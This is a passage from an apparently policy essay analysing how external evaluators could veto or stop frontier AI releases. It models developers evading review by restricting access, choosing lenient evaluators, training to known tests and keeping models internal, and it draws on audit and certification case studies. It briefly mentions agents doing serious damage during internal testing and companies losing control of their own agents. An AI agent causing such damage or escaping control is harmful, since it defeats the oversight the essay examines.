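The cost of restricting access makes the biggest difference. If it rises from 2 units to 6, restricting access costs 12 in total, and the developer adds safeguards instead. The break-even point is 5.5 units. A modest fine for obstructing evaluators, or a rule that lets evaluators tell the public when they saw too little, could be enough. Anthropic's proposed framework would also raise the cost of restricting access, by making it a violation to give an evaluator too little time or access.

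A harsher penalty for failing is less effective. If a blocked release costs the developer 200 units instead of 100, its cheapest choice is to both add safeguards and restrict access, at a cost of 13. The developer adds no safeguards until the penalty reaches about 178.

The example also assumes that a developer doesn't mind releasing a flawed model if nobody finds out. Real developers can face lawsuits, and many of their staff care about the harm. Suppose a developer would lose 35 units from the release of a flawed model itself. With publication it would still do nothing, because its expected loss would be 8.4 units, compared with 10.1 if it added safeguards. With a veto it would add safeguards, for an expected loss of 12.0 units, compared with 12.9 if it restricted access. So for this developer the veto works even without guaranteed access. A developer that would lose more than about 46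 units would add the safeguards even without a veto.

### Formal and real authority

An evaluator can have the right to stop a release without knowing enough to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority".

In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. At first, neither knows what they would gain from any project. Each can work to find out, and more work raises the chance of learning the gains from all of them. Some projects are bad enough that a person who has learned nothing would rather choose none than pick at random. Their interests partly overlap, the subordinate's pay is fixed, and nobody can write a contract in advance that names the right project.

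An uninformed boss approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because the boss expects the proposal to be better than doing nothing. The boss can still refuse, but the subordinate has the real authority. An evaluator with a veto but very little access could end up in the boss's position.

That result depends on the assumption that the subordinate's favourite project doesn't harm the boss. A dangerous model might well harm the public, so the assumption is doubtful here. Aghion and Tirole relax it in a footnote. If one of the projects would harm the boss, and the subordinate can produce evidence the boss can check, an uninformed boss can refuse everything until the subordinate has ruled that project out.

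This is probably the best theoretical argument for a veto. If the evaluator blocked every model it hadn't been able to test properly, the developer in the example would lose 102 units by restricting access, so it would want the evaluator to see more. The veto has this effect only if the evaluator can tell when it has seen too little and is willing to block the release.

#### Less initiative

In the model, keeping control also has a drawback, because the subordinate puts less work into looking for projects. The subordinate gets their favourite project only when the boss hasn't learned enough to overrule them. If the boss's chance of becoming informed rises from 30% to 70%, the subordinate's expected reward for finding that project falls from 70% of its value to 30%.

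A developer might look less hard for dangers in its own models if a worrying internal result could lead to a veto. This would be a serious loss, because the developer's staff know the model best and can test it for longer than external evaluators can.

Aghion and Tirole contrast their result with cases where both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes. In those cases, more checking makes people behave better. A veto for skipping a required test is closer to those cases than a veto based on an evaluator's general judgement of danger, so it should do less to discourage a developer from looking for problems.

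#### Why a developer might bring the evaluator in late

A boss investigates less when a decision is urgent. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working it out formally, that a subordinate might therefore submit a project late if the boss would dislike it. The boss would have less time to find a reason to overrule it, but the delay could also raise suspicion and lead the boss to investigate more closely. A developer that gives an evaluator one week to test a model before launch may be in a hurry, but an evaluator with a veto would have good reason to ask why.

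### Does an evaluator with more control hear less?

Suppose the subordinate has information that would make the boss's own investigation easier, and sharing it takes no effort. When the boss has authority, the subordinate gains from sharing it only if β is greater than e, where β is the share of their best outcome the subordinate can expect if the boss chooses, and e is the subordinate's own chance of learning which project they want.

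If β is 0.3 and e is 0.8, every 10-point rise in the boss's chance of being informed lowers the subordinate's expected benefit by about 5% of their best outcome, so they keep quiet. If β is 0.9 instead, they gain about 1% and share the information. A subordinate who has the final say always gains from a better-informed boss in this model. The boss therefore hears more after giving authority away when interests differ sharply, but may hear more by keeping it when interests are close and sharing takes some effort.

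A developer and an evaluator may largely agree about an early checkpoint but disagree a week before launch, when any delay is expensive. An evaluator with a veto might therefore learn more by questioning the developer early.

#### When the evaluator has to take the developer's word

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) studies a decision-maker who knows less than their adviser. The decision-maker does better to hand the decision to the adviser than to ask for advice and decide alone, as long as their conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Keeping a veto is also usually worse than handing over the decision completely, unless the conflict is extreme.

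This result assumes that the decision-maker can't check what the adviser says. It also assumes that the adviser knows all the facts, that the decision-maker has no private information, and that both know how far their interests differ.

Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The evaluator wants restrictions exactly as strict as the risk, and the developer wants them 10 points looser. If the developer decides, the restrictions are always 10 points looser than the evaluator wants. If the evaluator decides but must rely on the developer to report the risk, it can't trust a precise answer, because the developer has a reason to understate the risk. The most it can learn is whether the risk is above or below 70. It then sets the restrictions at 85 if the risk is above 70 and at 35 if it is below, and is wrong by 14.5 points on average.

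If the developer wanted the restrictions 40 points looser, the evaluator would do better to keep control. It could learn nothing from the developer's answers, but if it set the restrictions at 50 every time, it would be off by only 25 points on average.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, point out that the case for handing over the decision weakens if the decision-maker has some information of their own, or if only the adviser knows how large the conflict is. Both are likely with frontier models, because evaluators run their own tests and a developer may be the only one who knows how much it has to hide. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, built a different model of the two rules in which the finding about vetoes doesn't hold.

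The theory gives a good reason to doubt a veto when the evaluator has to rely on what the developer tells it, but a much weaker reason when the evaluator runs its own tests and has access to internal records.

#### A laboratory test

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested some of this with people playing for payoffs. A "worker" knew which of four situations had occurred. In three of them the worker and the "manager" wanted the same project, and in the fourth they wanted opposite ones. The manager could listen to the worker and then decide, let the worker choose any project, or rule out some projects and let the worker choose from the rest.

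In the experiment, workers almost always told the truth when interests matched and distorted it when they conflicted. Overall, their messages were more informative than the simplest theoretical predictions. That is encouraging for ordinary evaluations, but a veto exists for cases where the developer wants to release a model and the evaluator thinks it shouldn't, and workers' messages were less informative under that kind of conflict.

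In a laboratory experiment, managers who handed over the decision ruled out more projects when a conflict was more likely. A regulator could do something similar by letting the developer decide how to release a model but ruling out a few options, such as publishing the weights. The developer would then have less reason to hide information than if it faced a complete ban. However, the experiment's results may not apply to an AI company deciding whether to delay a launch, because the company has far more at stake than the participants did.

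### Other ways to avoid a stop

Guaranteed access closes off the cheapest escape in the worked example. Developers would still have others.

#### Choosing a lenient evaluator

Suppose the developer must give its evaluator full access and a veto, but can choose between an evaluator that finds 70% of flaws and one that finds 30%. Hiring the weaker one and doing nothing else costs 6 units, while hiring the stronger one and adding safeguards costs 11.5. The developer therefore has no reason to improve the model.

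A company can end up with a weak evaluator without acting in bad faith. It may reasonably prefer one that is cheaper, works faster or already knows its staff. But evaluators that often stop releases would gradually lose work to those that rarely do.

A developer could also hire several evaluators confidentially and show the regulator only the best report. If three evaluators each find 70% of flaws, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one misses a given flaw is about 66%. If the developer had to submit every report and any evaluator could block the release, the chance of catching the flaw would rise to about 97%, but false alarms would also become more common.

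Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. Financial relationships would have to be public, and people would have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. These measures make a biased choice easier to see, but the developer still chooses the auditor. Anthropic suggests assigning evaluators at random in high-stakes cases, which would remove the developer's choice.

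#### Preparing for known tests

A developer that knows the tests can fix the dangers they measure, or just learn to pass them. If the engineers in the invented release blocked only the rewording that the tester had found, the model would pass a repeat of the same test, but an attacker could try a different rewording.

An evaluator with a veto has to tell the developer enough about a failure to fix it, which also shows the developer how to pass that test. The evaluator could keep some tests secret and write new ones for each review. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures rather than check the company's. Writing new tests takes more time and money than rerunning old ones, so a veto makes the evaluator's job more expensive.

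Preparing for a test can be useful. If a company hires hackers to attack its safeguards because it expects an evaluator to do the same, the safeguards will probably improve. Preparation is most likely to improve the test results without improving safety when the test is narrow and the developer knows exactly what it contains.

#### Small updates

Developers change their models and safeguards often, and evaluators can't fully review every change. Any rule therefore needs a threshold for requiring a new review, and a developer can stay below it. If a review is due only when an update raises a model's score on a dangerous task by more than 10%, five updates of 8% each would raise the score by about 47% without a review.

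A regulator could stop developers from avoiding review through a series of small updates by comparing each update with the last version an evaluator reviewed, instead of with the previous update. Brundage and colleagues would combine thorough periodic assessments with extra reviews after major changes and automated monitoring in between. Monitoring matters because a developer can also make a model more dangerous without retraining it, by giving it new tools such as access to a computer.

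If every change needed approval, a company might put off a safety fix to avoid starting a new review. To prevent this, changes that only tighten safeguards could go ahead immediately and be checked afterwards.

A rule can also be too narrow from the start. In 2021 New York City passed a law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Frontier developers may be better than most employers at finding gaps in a rule, since they have specialist lawyers and know their own models in detail.

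#### Longer internal use

A veto over release gives a company more reason to keep a model internal. Suppose access is guaranteed, so meeting the evaluator's demands costs 11.5 units. The company would keep the model internal if selling it would bring in only 10 units more than using it internally, but would add the safeguards and release it if selling it would bring in 50 more. Developers need revenue to pay for computing power, so most would probably still release most of their models.

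Developers may have more reason to keep models for internal use as the models get better at AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that a company could extend its lead over rivals by using its best model to speed up work on the next one. Selling access to the model would help those rivals catch up. The report says developers may therefore increasingly cut back on releases, and might use some of their most advanced systems only internally.

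They also acknowledge that in 2025 there was no public evidence either way on whether companies used internal systems with minimal scrutiny. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can do serious damage during internal testing, but it doesn't show that any company kept a model internal to avoid a review.

Keeping a model inside the company reduces some risks, because criminals can't simply buy access to it. But the company could still lose control of its own agents, with fewer outsiders watching. A power that also covered internal use, like the FRONTIER bill's stop order, would remove much of the incentive to keep models unreleased.

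### Competition between developers

A veto that binds one developer can hurt that company without making the world much safer. Customers who can't get its model may buy a rival's, which could have the same flaw.

Suppose four developers each release a model with a 20% chance of a serious flaw. If the flaws are independent, there is a 59% chance that at least one flawed model reaches the public. In the worked example, a veto with guaranteed access reduces a developer's chance of releasing a flawed model to 1.5%. The overall chance depends on how many developers the veto binds.

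| Who the veto binds | Chance that at least one flawed model reaches the public |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 59% |
| One developer | 50% |
| Three developers in the same country | 24% |
| All four | 6% |

A single developer might still accept a veto if its customers or insurers valued the extra assurance. A contract could create the veto without waiting for a law. But the developer could decline to renew the contract after a costly stop, and its managers would be under pressure to do so if rivals were gaining customers.

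A national law is harder to avoid. If every developer in a country has to pay for safeguards, none of them is at a disadvantage to the others for doing so. They could still be at a disadvantage to foreign companies, and lawmakers would often hear this argument. A country can instead apply its law to every model sold there, including those from foreign developers, as the EU does. A company might then release its model elsewhere first or stay out of that market.

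A veto that bound every developer would remove most of these problems, but governments would have to agree on it and check that others complied. They would also need similar standards, or developers could shop for a lenient country just as they might shop for a lenient evaluator.

Even a universal veto wouldn't end the race to release, because a developer whose model failed would still lose customers to one whose model passed. This gives developers a reason to do well in evaluations, but also to rush or to hide problems.

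### Coordinated pausing

A 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett would have made rivals stop as well. By then ARC Evals, which later became METR, had tested GPT-4 and two Claude models and concluded that the versions it tested didn't have the dangerous abilities it was looking for. Alaga and Schuett asked what developers should do if a future test found some.

Under this scheme, a developer whose model failed a set of evaluations would stop training and releasing it. Once told, other developers would pause work on similar models, restrict access to any they had already released and hold back related research. The first developer would then contain its model, work out why it had failed and add protections. Developers would resume work only once the models met a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

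Alaga and Schuett described four ways to organise this:

- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers sign a contract with each other, with penalties for breaking it.
- All the developers hire the same auditor and agree to pause when it reports a failure.
- A law requires outside tests and pauses, and a regulator decides when work can resume.

The shared auditor would have held something close to an evaluator's veto over a whole industry, because developers would have needed its permission to restart. Alaga and Schuett thought this version was particularly promising and more realistic than a law. They ranked voluntary pausing last because a single developer that refused to take part might cause severe harm.

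They also expected developers to resist giving one auditor so much power, and thought developers might agree only if they trusted the auditor, considered its tests objective and saw their main competitors join. If developers could use different auditors, a developer that had fallen behind might want its own auditor to report a failure, so that all the others would have to stop while it caught up.

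Competition law was another obstacle, because rivals that agree to keep products off the market can break antitrust rules in the United States and the EU. Separate agreements between each developer and a third party might avoid this, but Alaga and Schuett weren't antitrust specialists and recommended that developers get a legal opinion.

In a survey of 51 experts, 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Supporting a pause in a survey is much easier than signing a contract that lets a rival's failed test stop your own work. None of the agreements, laws or bills described so far would make one developer pause because another's model had failed a test.

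#### A weaker reason to invest in safeguards

Coordinated pausing can also weaken a developer's incentive to add safeguards, because a blocked developer loses fewer customers if its rivals have to pause too. If 60 of the 100 units that a blocked release costs come from customers who leave for rivals, a coordinated pause reduces the cost to 40. Even with guaranteed access, the developer then does nothing, because that costs it 5.6 units and adding safeguards costs 9.4.

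The shared pause protects the developer that failed from some of the consequences, and delays its rivals over a flaw they didn't cause. It may still be worthwhile, because if one model has a dangerous ability, similar models may have it too. But rivals should be able to resume as soon as they show that their own models are safe. The developer that failed would then lose customers until it fixed the problem, which would restore much of the incentive to avoid failing.

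### How developers responded to government stops

The withdrawal of Fable in June 2026 is the clearest example of how a developer reacts to a stop. Anthropic complied but objected that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* This complaint also bears on whether a stop power works as intended, because a developer that expects to be stopped over a minor flaw whatever it does has little reason to pay for better safeguards.

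Even so, Anthropic added a safeguard and promised the government earlier access to future models, and OpenAI cooperated more closely while the government was holding up GPT-5.6. The developer in the worked example restricts access when threatened, but these companies needed the government's agreement before they could sell their models freely, so withholding information would probably have prolonged the restrictions. An evaluator that approves a model unless it finds a flaw gives the developer a reason to withhold information. The government also didn't depend on Anthropic to discover the problem, because Amazon reported it. Both facts support a rule that a developer can't release a model until the evaluator has seen enough.

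The evidence is still limited. Both stops came from a government with many other ways to pressure a company, and both were in the news, which made it harder to resist openly. Much of Anthropic's safety work on Fable also came before the order.

*Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown* (Happy Mag) reports that Anthropic also agreed to help develop an industry framework for dealing with serious safety problems without shutting down whole products. A company that has just lost its best model for 18 days has an obvious interest in narrower remedies. Such remedies could also make a stop power more useful, because an authority may be more willing to switch off one dangerous function than an entire model.

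## Do reviewers who can refuse or stop something use that power?

Many reviewers don't use that power, especially when the company under review chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, 29% of ordinary pollution audits falsely reported that a factory met the legal limit. A German certifier visited a French maker of breast implants eight times without discovering that it used industrial silicone. But reviewers respond to incentives. When an experiment changed who chose, paid and checked the Gujarat auditors, false reports fell by 80%. Drug regulators face pressure to refuse, which can make them do so too often.

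### Why an evaluator might hold back

The most obvious reason not to stop a release is money. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may lose them if it stops a release, and other developers will hear about it.

An evaluator that takes no fees still needs AI companies to give it access to their models. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. Some METR staff also have close personal relationships with people who work there. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably met those they assess.

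The risk of lawsuits could make an evaluator more or less willing to block a release. Victims might sue over a disaster it failed to prevent, and a developer might sue over sales lost to a blocked release. A small nonprofit would probably worry more about the developer, because the lost sales would be immediate and easy to calculate.

Fear of blame can also discourage an evaluator from blocking a launch. Everyone can see the lost sales if the evaluator is wrong, but if the block prevents a disaster, the developer can still claim that none would have happened.

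An example with invented numbers shows how much the evaluator's own incentives matter. Suppose a needless delay does the public 5 units of harm and a dangerous release does 100. The public should want a model blocked whenever the chance of danger is above about 5% (5 ÷ (5 + 100) = 0.048). Now suppose the evaluator loses 8 units if it blocks a safe model, but only 2 if it clears a dangerous one, because nobody may trace the harm back to its report. It will block only if it thinks the chance of danger is above 80%. If the client would leave even after a correct block, the evaluator will never block, since it would lose 8 units by blocking and at most 2 by clearing the model.

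Many evaluators chose this work because they worry about the harm, so they would lose more than 2 units from a miss. But an organisation that relies only on its staff's conscience is asking them to act against its interests whenever they find something serious.

### Drug regulators have the opposite problem

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market, and drug companies can't choose a more lenient agency instead. When the FDA approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and Congress holds hearings. But patients who die waiting for a good drug that the FDA has delayed usually never learn that it could have saved them. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, complained that he couldn't find a single case of Congress investigating a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

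In the numerical example, a reviewer who loses 20 units for a miss and 0.1 for a false alarm will block once the chance of danger reaches 0.5%, about a tenth of the threshold the public would want.

*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) estimates whether the FDA's standard for approving drugs is too strict. A conventional trial gives a drug that doesn't work a 2.5% chance of passing. The paper looks for the best threshold for each disease by comparing the harm from approving a useless drug with the harm from rejecting a good one, using American data on death and disability. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%, roughly ten times looser than the usual one. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was slightly too lenient.

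The FDA therefore isn't too cautious about everything. The result depends on the weight given to each kind of harm in the model, and the FDA could produce the same pattern by habitually using one threshold for every disease, without any fear of blame. Still, the result shows that a regulator can be far too strict where delay does the most damage.

Pressure from patient groups can counteract this by making the harm from delay visible. *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (Carpenter, 2002) found that the FDA approved drugs faster when the disease had richer patient organisations and more press coverage.

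An AI evaluator that developers hire will tend to block too little. A government reviewer with a secure budget might block too much, because the public would blame it for any attack that used an approved model. The FRONTIER bill's threat to revoke an IVO's licence after a miss also encourages blocking more, although the developer still chooses and pays the IVO.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to change reviewers' behaviour comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits. Since 1996, the most polluting factories in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The auditors couldn't close a factory themselves, but the regulator could fine or close one based on a bad report, so an honest auditor had something like the power of referral.

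*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit market in which almost nobody trusted the reports. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, which suggests that some auditors never took them. The regulator barely looked at the results.

The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half to a different system for two years.

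| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Independent engineers, who repeated 20% of them without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In year two, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on accuracy |

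Near the end of the second year, engineers also took unannounced readings at a sample of the ordinary factories. Auditors there had reported a suspicious number of results just below the legal limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

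Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories reduced their pollution the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Honest reports might have had much less effect if the regulator had ignored them.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it doesn't show how well each would work alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes support each other. If factories still picked their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work, even with some checks. If nobody checked the readings, a factory could bribe even a better-paid auditor. They also found some non-randomised evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself.

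METR's refusal to take money from AI companies resembles one of the four changes, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose METR, and no independent body repeats a random sample of its work.

### The breast implant certifier

The auditors in Gujarat could only report, but TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, could stop a product from being sold. Under EU law it was a "notified body", a private organisation that assesses medical devices. A maker of high-risk devices chose its own notified body and needed that body's certificate to sell them. If the notified body found that the maker no longer met the requirements, it had to suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the maker fixed the problem. This power is close to the veto that some people want evaluators to have over AI.

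TÜV certified Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV made eight visits to PIP, all announced in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or ordered an examination of the implants, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). The French authorities found the industrial silicone in 2010.

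TÜV could hardly withdraw a certificate over a fraud it didn't know about. It mainly failed to look, though the clues weren't especially technical. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that a French appeals court found in 2021 that TÜV should have noticed the gap between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only approved supplier and the number of implants it made.

#### Did it have to look?

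TÜV argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants. A French appeals court cleared it of liability in 2015 (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015), but France's highest court overturned that ruling in 2018.

In its 2017 judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. But once a body had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, it had to take all necessary steps. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the body's duty to withdraw certificates would be "a dead letter".

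Under that interpretation, a certifier must act on suspicion but needn't search for anything suspicious, so it can avoid liability by not searching. The European Commission had already recommended in 2013, after the PIP scandal, that notified bodies add unannounced audits to their other assessments (text reproduced by Lexaris). French courts have become stricter since the 2017 judgment. In 2024 the highest court held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, 2025).

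#### Liability arrived late

The lawsuits have lasted longer than TÜV's work for PIP. The news agency EFE reports that France's highest court confirmed TÜV's liability in May 2023. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* emphasises that the same rulings overturned three appeal judgments in whole or in part. Both accounts could be right, because a court can accept that a company is liable and still reject part of the judgment against it.

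In January 2026 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay final damages of between €6,000 and €47,000 each to 371 women, and their lawyer expects more decisions over the next two years. These first final awards in the series came about 16 years after the discovery of the fraud. Such a distant threat does little to influence a manager deciding whether to upset a client. An AI evaluator might no longer exist by the time a court decided it had been careless.

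### The Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike TÜV, which was a separate company, some reviewers in American aviation work for the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees act on its behalf when they check whether a design meets the agency's rules, because it doesn't have enough specialists to check everything and Boeing's engineers know the aircraft best.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a new flight-control system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. One of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had raised concerns in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation and the effect of bad sensor data. The concerns stayed inside Boeing and didn't lead to adequate design changes, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development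 & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed the rules. Compliance is weak evidence that the rules were adequate. If a reviewer can meet every requirement and the agency still doesn't hear about the most important problem, the agency needs a different way to receive warnings.

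Government staff also faced pressure, even though they were publicly paid. Several career officials told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure about cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the agency's aviation safety staff, 49% of those who responded thought the agency wouldn't address safety concerns, and 34% gave fear of retribution as one reason colleagues don't report them.

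The FAA also hesitated to use its strongest power. After the first crash, in October 2018, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency issued instructions for pilots and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came on 10 March 2019. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had already acted.

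Grounding a fleet costs airlines a lot of money, and the FAA expected trained pilots to manage until the fix was ready. An AI regulator would face a similar choice if a widely used model had a serious flaw and the developer promised a new safeguard within weeks.

### When financial auditors walk away

The reviewers discussed so far mostly stayed in their jobs and kept quiet. Financial auditors can resign instead. An auditor is an accounting firm that a company pays to check its yearly accounts and give an opinion on whether they are reliable. The auditor can't stop the company from selling anything, but a company needs audited accounts to stay on an American stock exchange, so an auditor that resigns or refuses to sign can cause it serious trouble.

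#### What they have to report

If the auditor of a US-listed company leaves, the company must announce it within four business days. It must say whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any serious disagreements they had over the accounts in roughly the past two years. The company must also ask the auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with this description, and publish the letter, so the auditor can contradict the company in public.

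An auditor can also withdraw an opinion it gave earlier. Once it tells the company that investors shouldn't rely on that opinion, the company again has four business days to announce this. If the company refuses, American auditing standards direct the auditor to warn regulators and anyone it knows is relying on the accounts.

The rule is stricter for illegal acts. If an auditor reports a serious one to the board because managers haven't dealt with it, the board must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, within one business day. If the board doesn't, the auditor must tell the SEC itself within one more day, even if the auditor resigns. The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what it writes in that report.

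Auditors rarely use this procedure. The US Government Accountability Office counted only about 30 such reports in the procedure's first seven years, which included the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Boards may usually have acted before auditors had to report them, which would mean the rule was working. But auditors also missed or tolerated some very large frauds, and although they were protected from lawsuits, the companies they audited still paid them.

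Under British law, an auditor who resigns can require the directors to call a shareholders' meeting to hear why it resigned. The directors have 21 days to call the meeting and must hold it within 28 days of giving notice.

#### What happens afterwards

Shu (2000) found in *Auditor Resignations* that auditors were more likely to resign when a client's legal risks grew, and that the client's share price tended to fall when they did. Part of this fall may be due to existing trouble, which a resignation often reveals.

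Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, a large maker of AI servers, in the middle of an audit in October 2024, saying it could no longer rely on what the company's management and audit committee told it. The company announced the resignation four business days later, and its shares fell by about a third that day. It then had to find another auditor and finish its overdue accounts or risk removal from the stock exchange.

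A special committee set up by the company's board later reported finding no evidence of misconduct, and the new auditor approved the accounts without requiring changes to earlier ones. The first auditor may have raised a false alarm, or the second may have had better information by then. Either way, the resignation forced the company to let someone else check its accounts.

A withdrawn audit opinion doesn't always mean the accounts were wrong. In 2013 KPMG withdrew its opinions on several years of accounts at the nutrition company Herbalife because a KPMG partner had leaked inside information about the company. Another firm repeated the audits and found nothing that materially changed the accounts. If KPMG had left without giving a reason, investors might reasonably have suspected fraud.

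Auditors who stay can also warn that a company may not survive the next year. *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson et al., 2013), a review of the research, reported that roughly half of companies that went bankrupt had received no such warning, while at least 80% of the companies that received one survived the following year. Auditors therefore miss many bankruptcies and raise many false alarms, despite long experience and detailed standards.

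### What makes evaluator withdrawal work

The right to withdraw is separate from a veto. An evaluator that can't block a release can still refuse to have its name attached to it, even if it has seen too little to call the model dangerous. Ernst & Young was able to resign without proving fraud, by explaining that it no longer trusted what it was being told.

Withdrawal works only if people find out about it, the evaluator can explain it, and someone is then required to act. Current agreements meet these conditions unevenly.

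| | Does the departure become public? | Can the reviewer give its reasons? | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a US-listed company | Yes, within four business days | Yes, in a published letter | Yes, the company needs another auditor |
| METR at Anthropic | Probably, because the arrangement is public | Mostly, apart from narrow redactions | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Probably, because the arrangement is public | Partly, with limits on what employees said | No |
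| Testers under OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Only if OpenAI approves | Only if OpenAI approves | No |

No published term requires Anthropic or OpenAI to announce that an evaluator has left. METR could probably announce its own departure, since it has the right to publish its findings on the company's practices. A tester under the 2025 excerpts would find this much harder, because even the terms of its agreement are confidential.

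METR takes no fees from developers, so its threat to resign is more credible than one from a firm that developers pay. If it resigned, though, it would lose its access and some of its influence over the developer's behavior.

#### SecureBio stayed

SecureBio's evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model in 2026 shows how hard it can be for an evaluator to withdraw. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days before the release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and got four, NPR reports. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

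SecureBio did the work and published how little time it had. That was probably better than refusing, because nothing required OpenAI to wait and a refusal would have left the public knowing less about biological risks. But as long as evaluators face that choice, developers can keep giving them too little time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

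A law could change this with fairly little burden. It could require a developer to announce an evaluator's departure within a few days, publish the evaluator's explanation with only security redactions, and find a qualified replacement before its next frontier release. The replacement should have to ask the previous evaluator why it left, as American auditors must before they accept a new client. Otherwise, the developer could respond to a principled resignation by hiring someone less demanding.

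Under the White House Accord, a signatory that lost its evaluator could apparently keep its promise by hiring another one. The accord doesn't require the new evaluator to find out what went wrong.

### What carries over to AI

The failures in these cases apply to AI more readily than the remedies do. AI evaluators depend on the companies they review, much as the Gujarat auditors did, and a developer's own safety staff have some of the same conflicts of interest as the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. If safety staff hold a stop power, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, they should also be able to report directly to someone outside the company, so that they don't have to rely on a manager to pass on their concerns.

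Unannounced checks and reviews of ordinary business records should also work for AI. TÜV could have compared gel purchases with implant sales. An AI evaluator could compare a developer's account of its internal use of a model with logs of the computing power the model used. This could reveal that hundreds of agents had been running when the company reported twenty, though it wouldn't show whether the model was dangerous.

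#### Few evaluators and few clients

Random assignment is harder to copy. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms served several hundred factories. NPR reports that only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations exist worldwide, and far fewer can assess a specialised danger such as biological weapons. If only two are qualified, choosing one at random does little to stop a developer from cultivating good relations with both.

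Each client also matters more to an AI evaluator. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 factories a year, so losing one meant losing about 7% of its work. An evaluator with five client developers loses 20% when one leaves, and may also lose its only chance to study that company's models. A central fund could replace only the fee, so the law would also have to guarantee access.

The small number of evaluators could also help them. If the few groups qualified to test for a danger all refused to work on terms below the AEF-1 minimum, a developer couldn't avoid that minimum by switching between them. Evaluators would need advice on competition law before agreeing to this, and the developer could still hire an unqualified firm unless a law or its customers required a qualified one.

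#### No agreed measurement

The Gujarat engineers could repeat an auditor's measurement with the same equipment, usually within about two weeks, and compare the result with a legal limit. A second AI evaluator could also rerun a sample of the first one's tests on a saved copy of the model, which would catch invented results and careless work. But if both evaluators used the same poor test, they would agree and could both be wrong about the danger.

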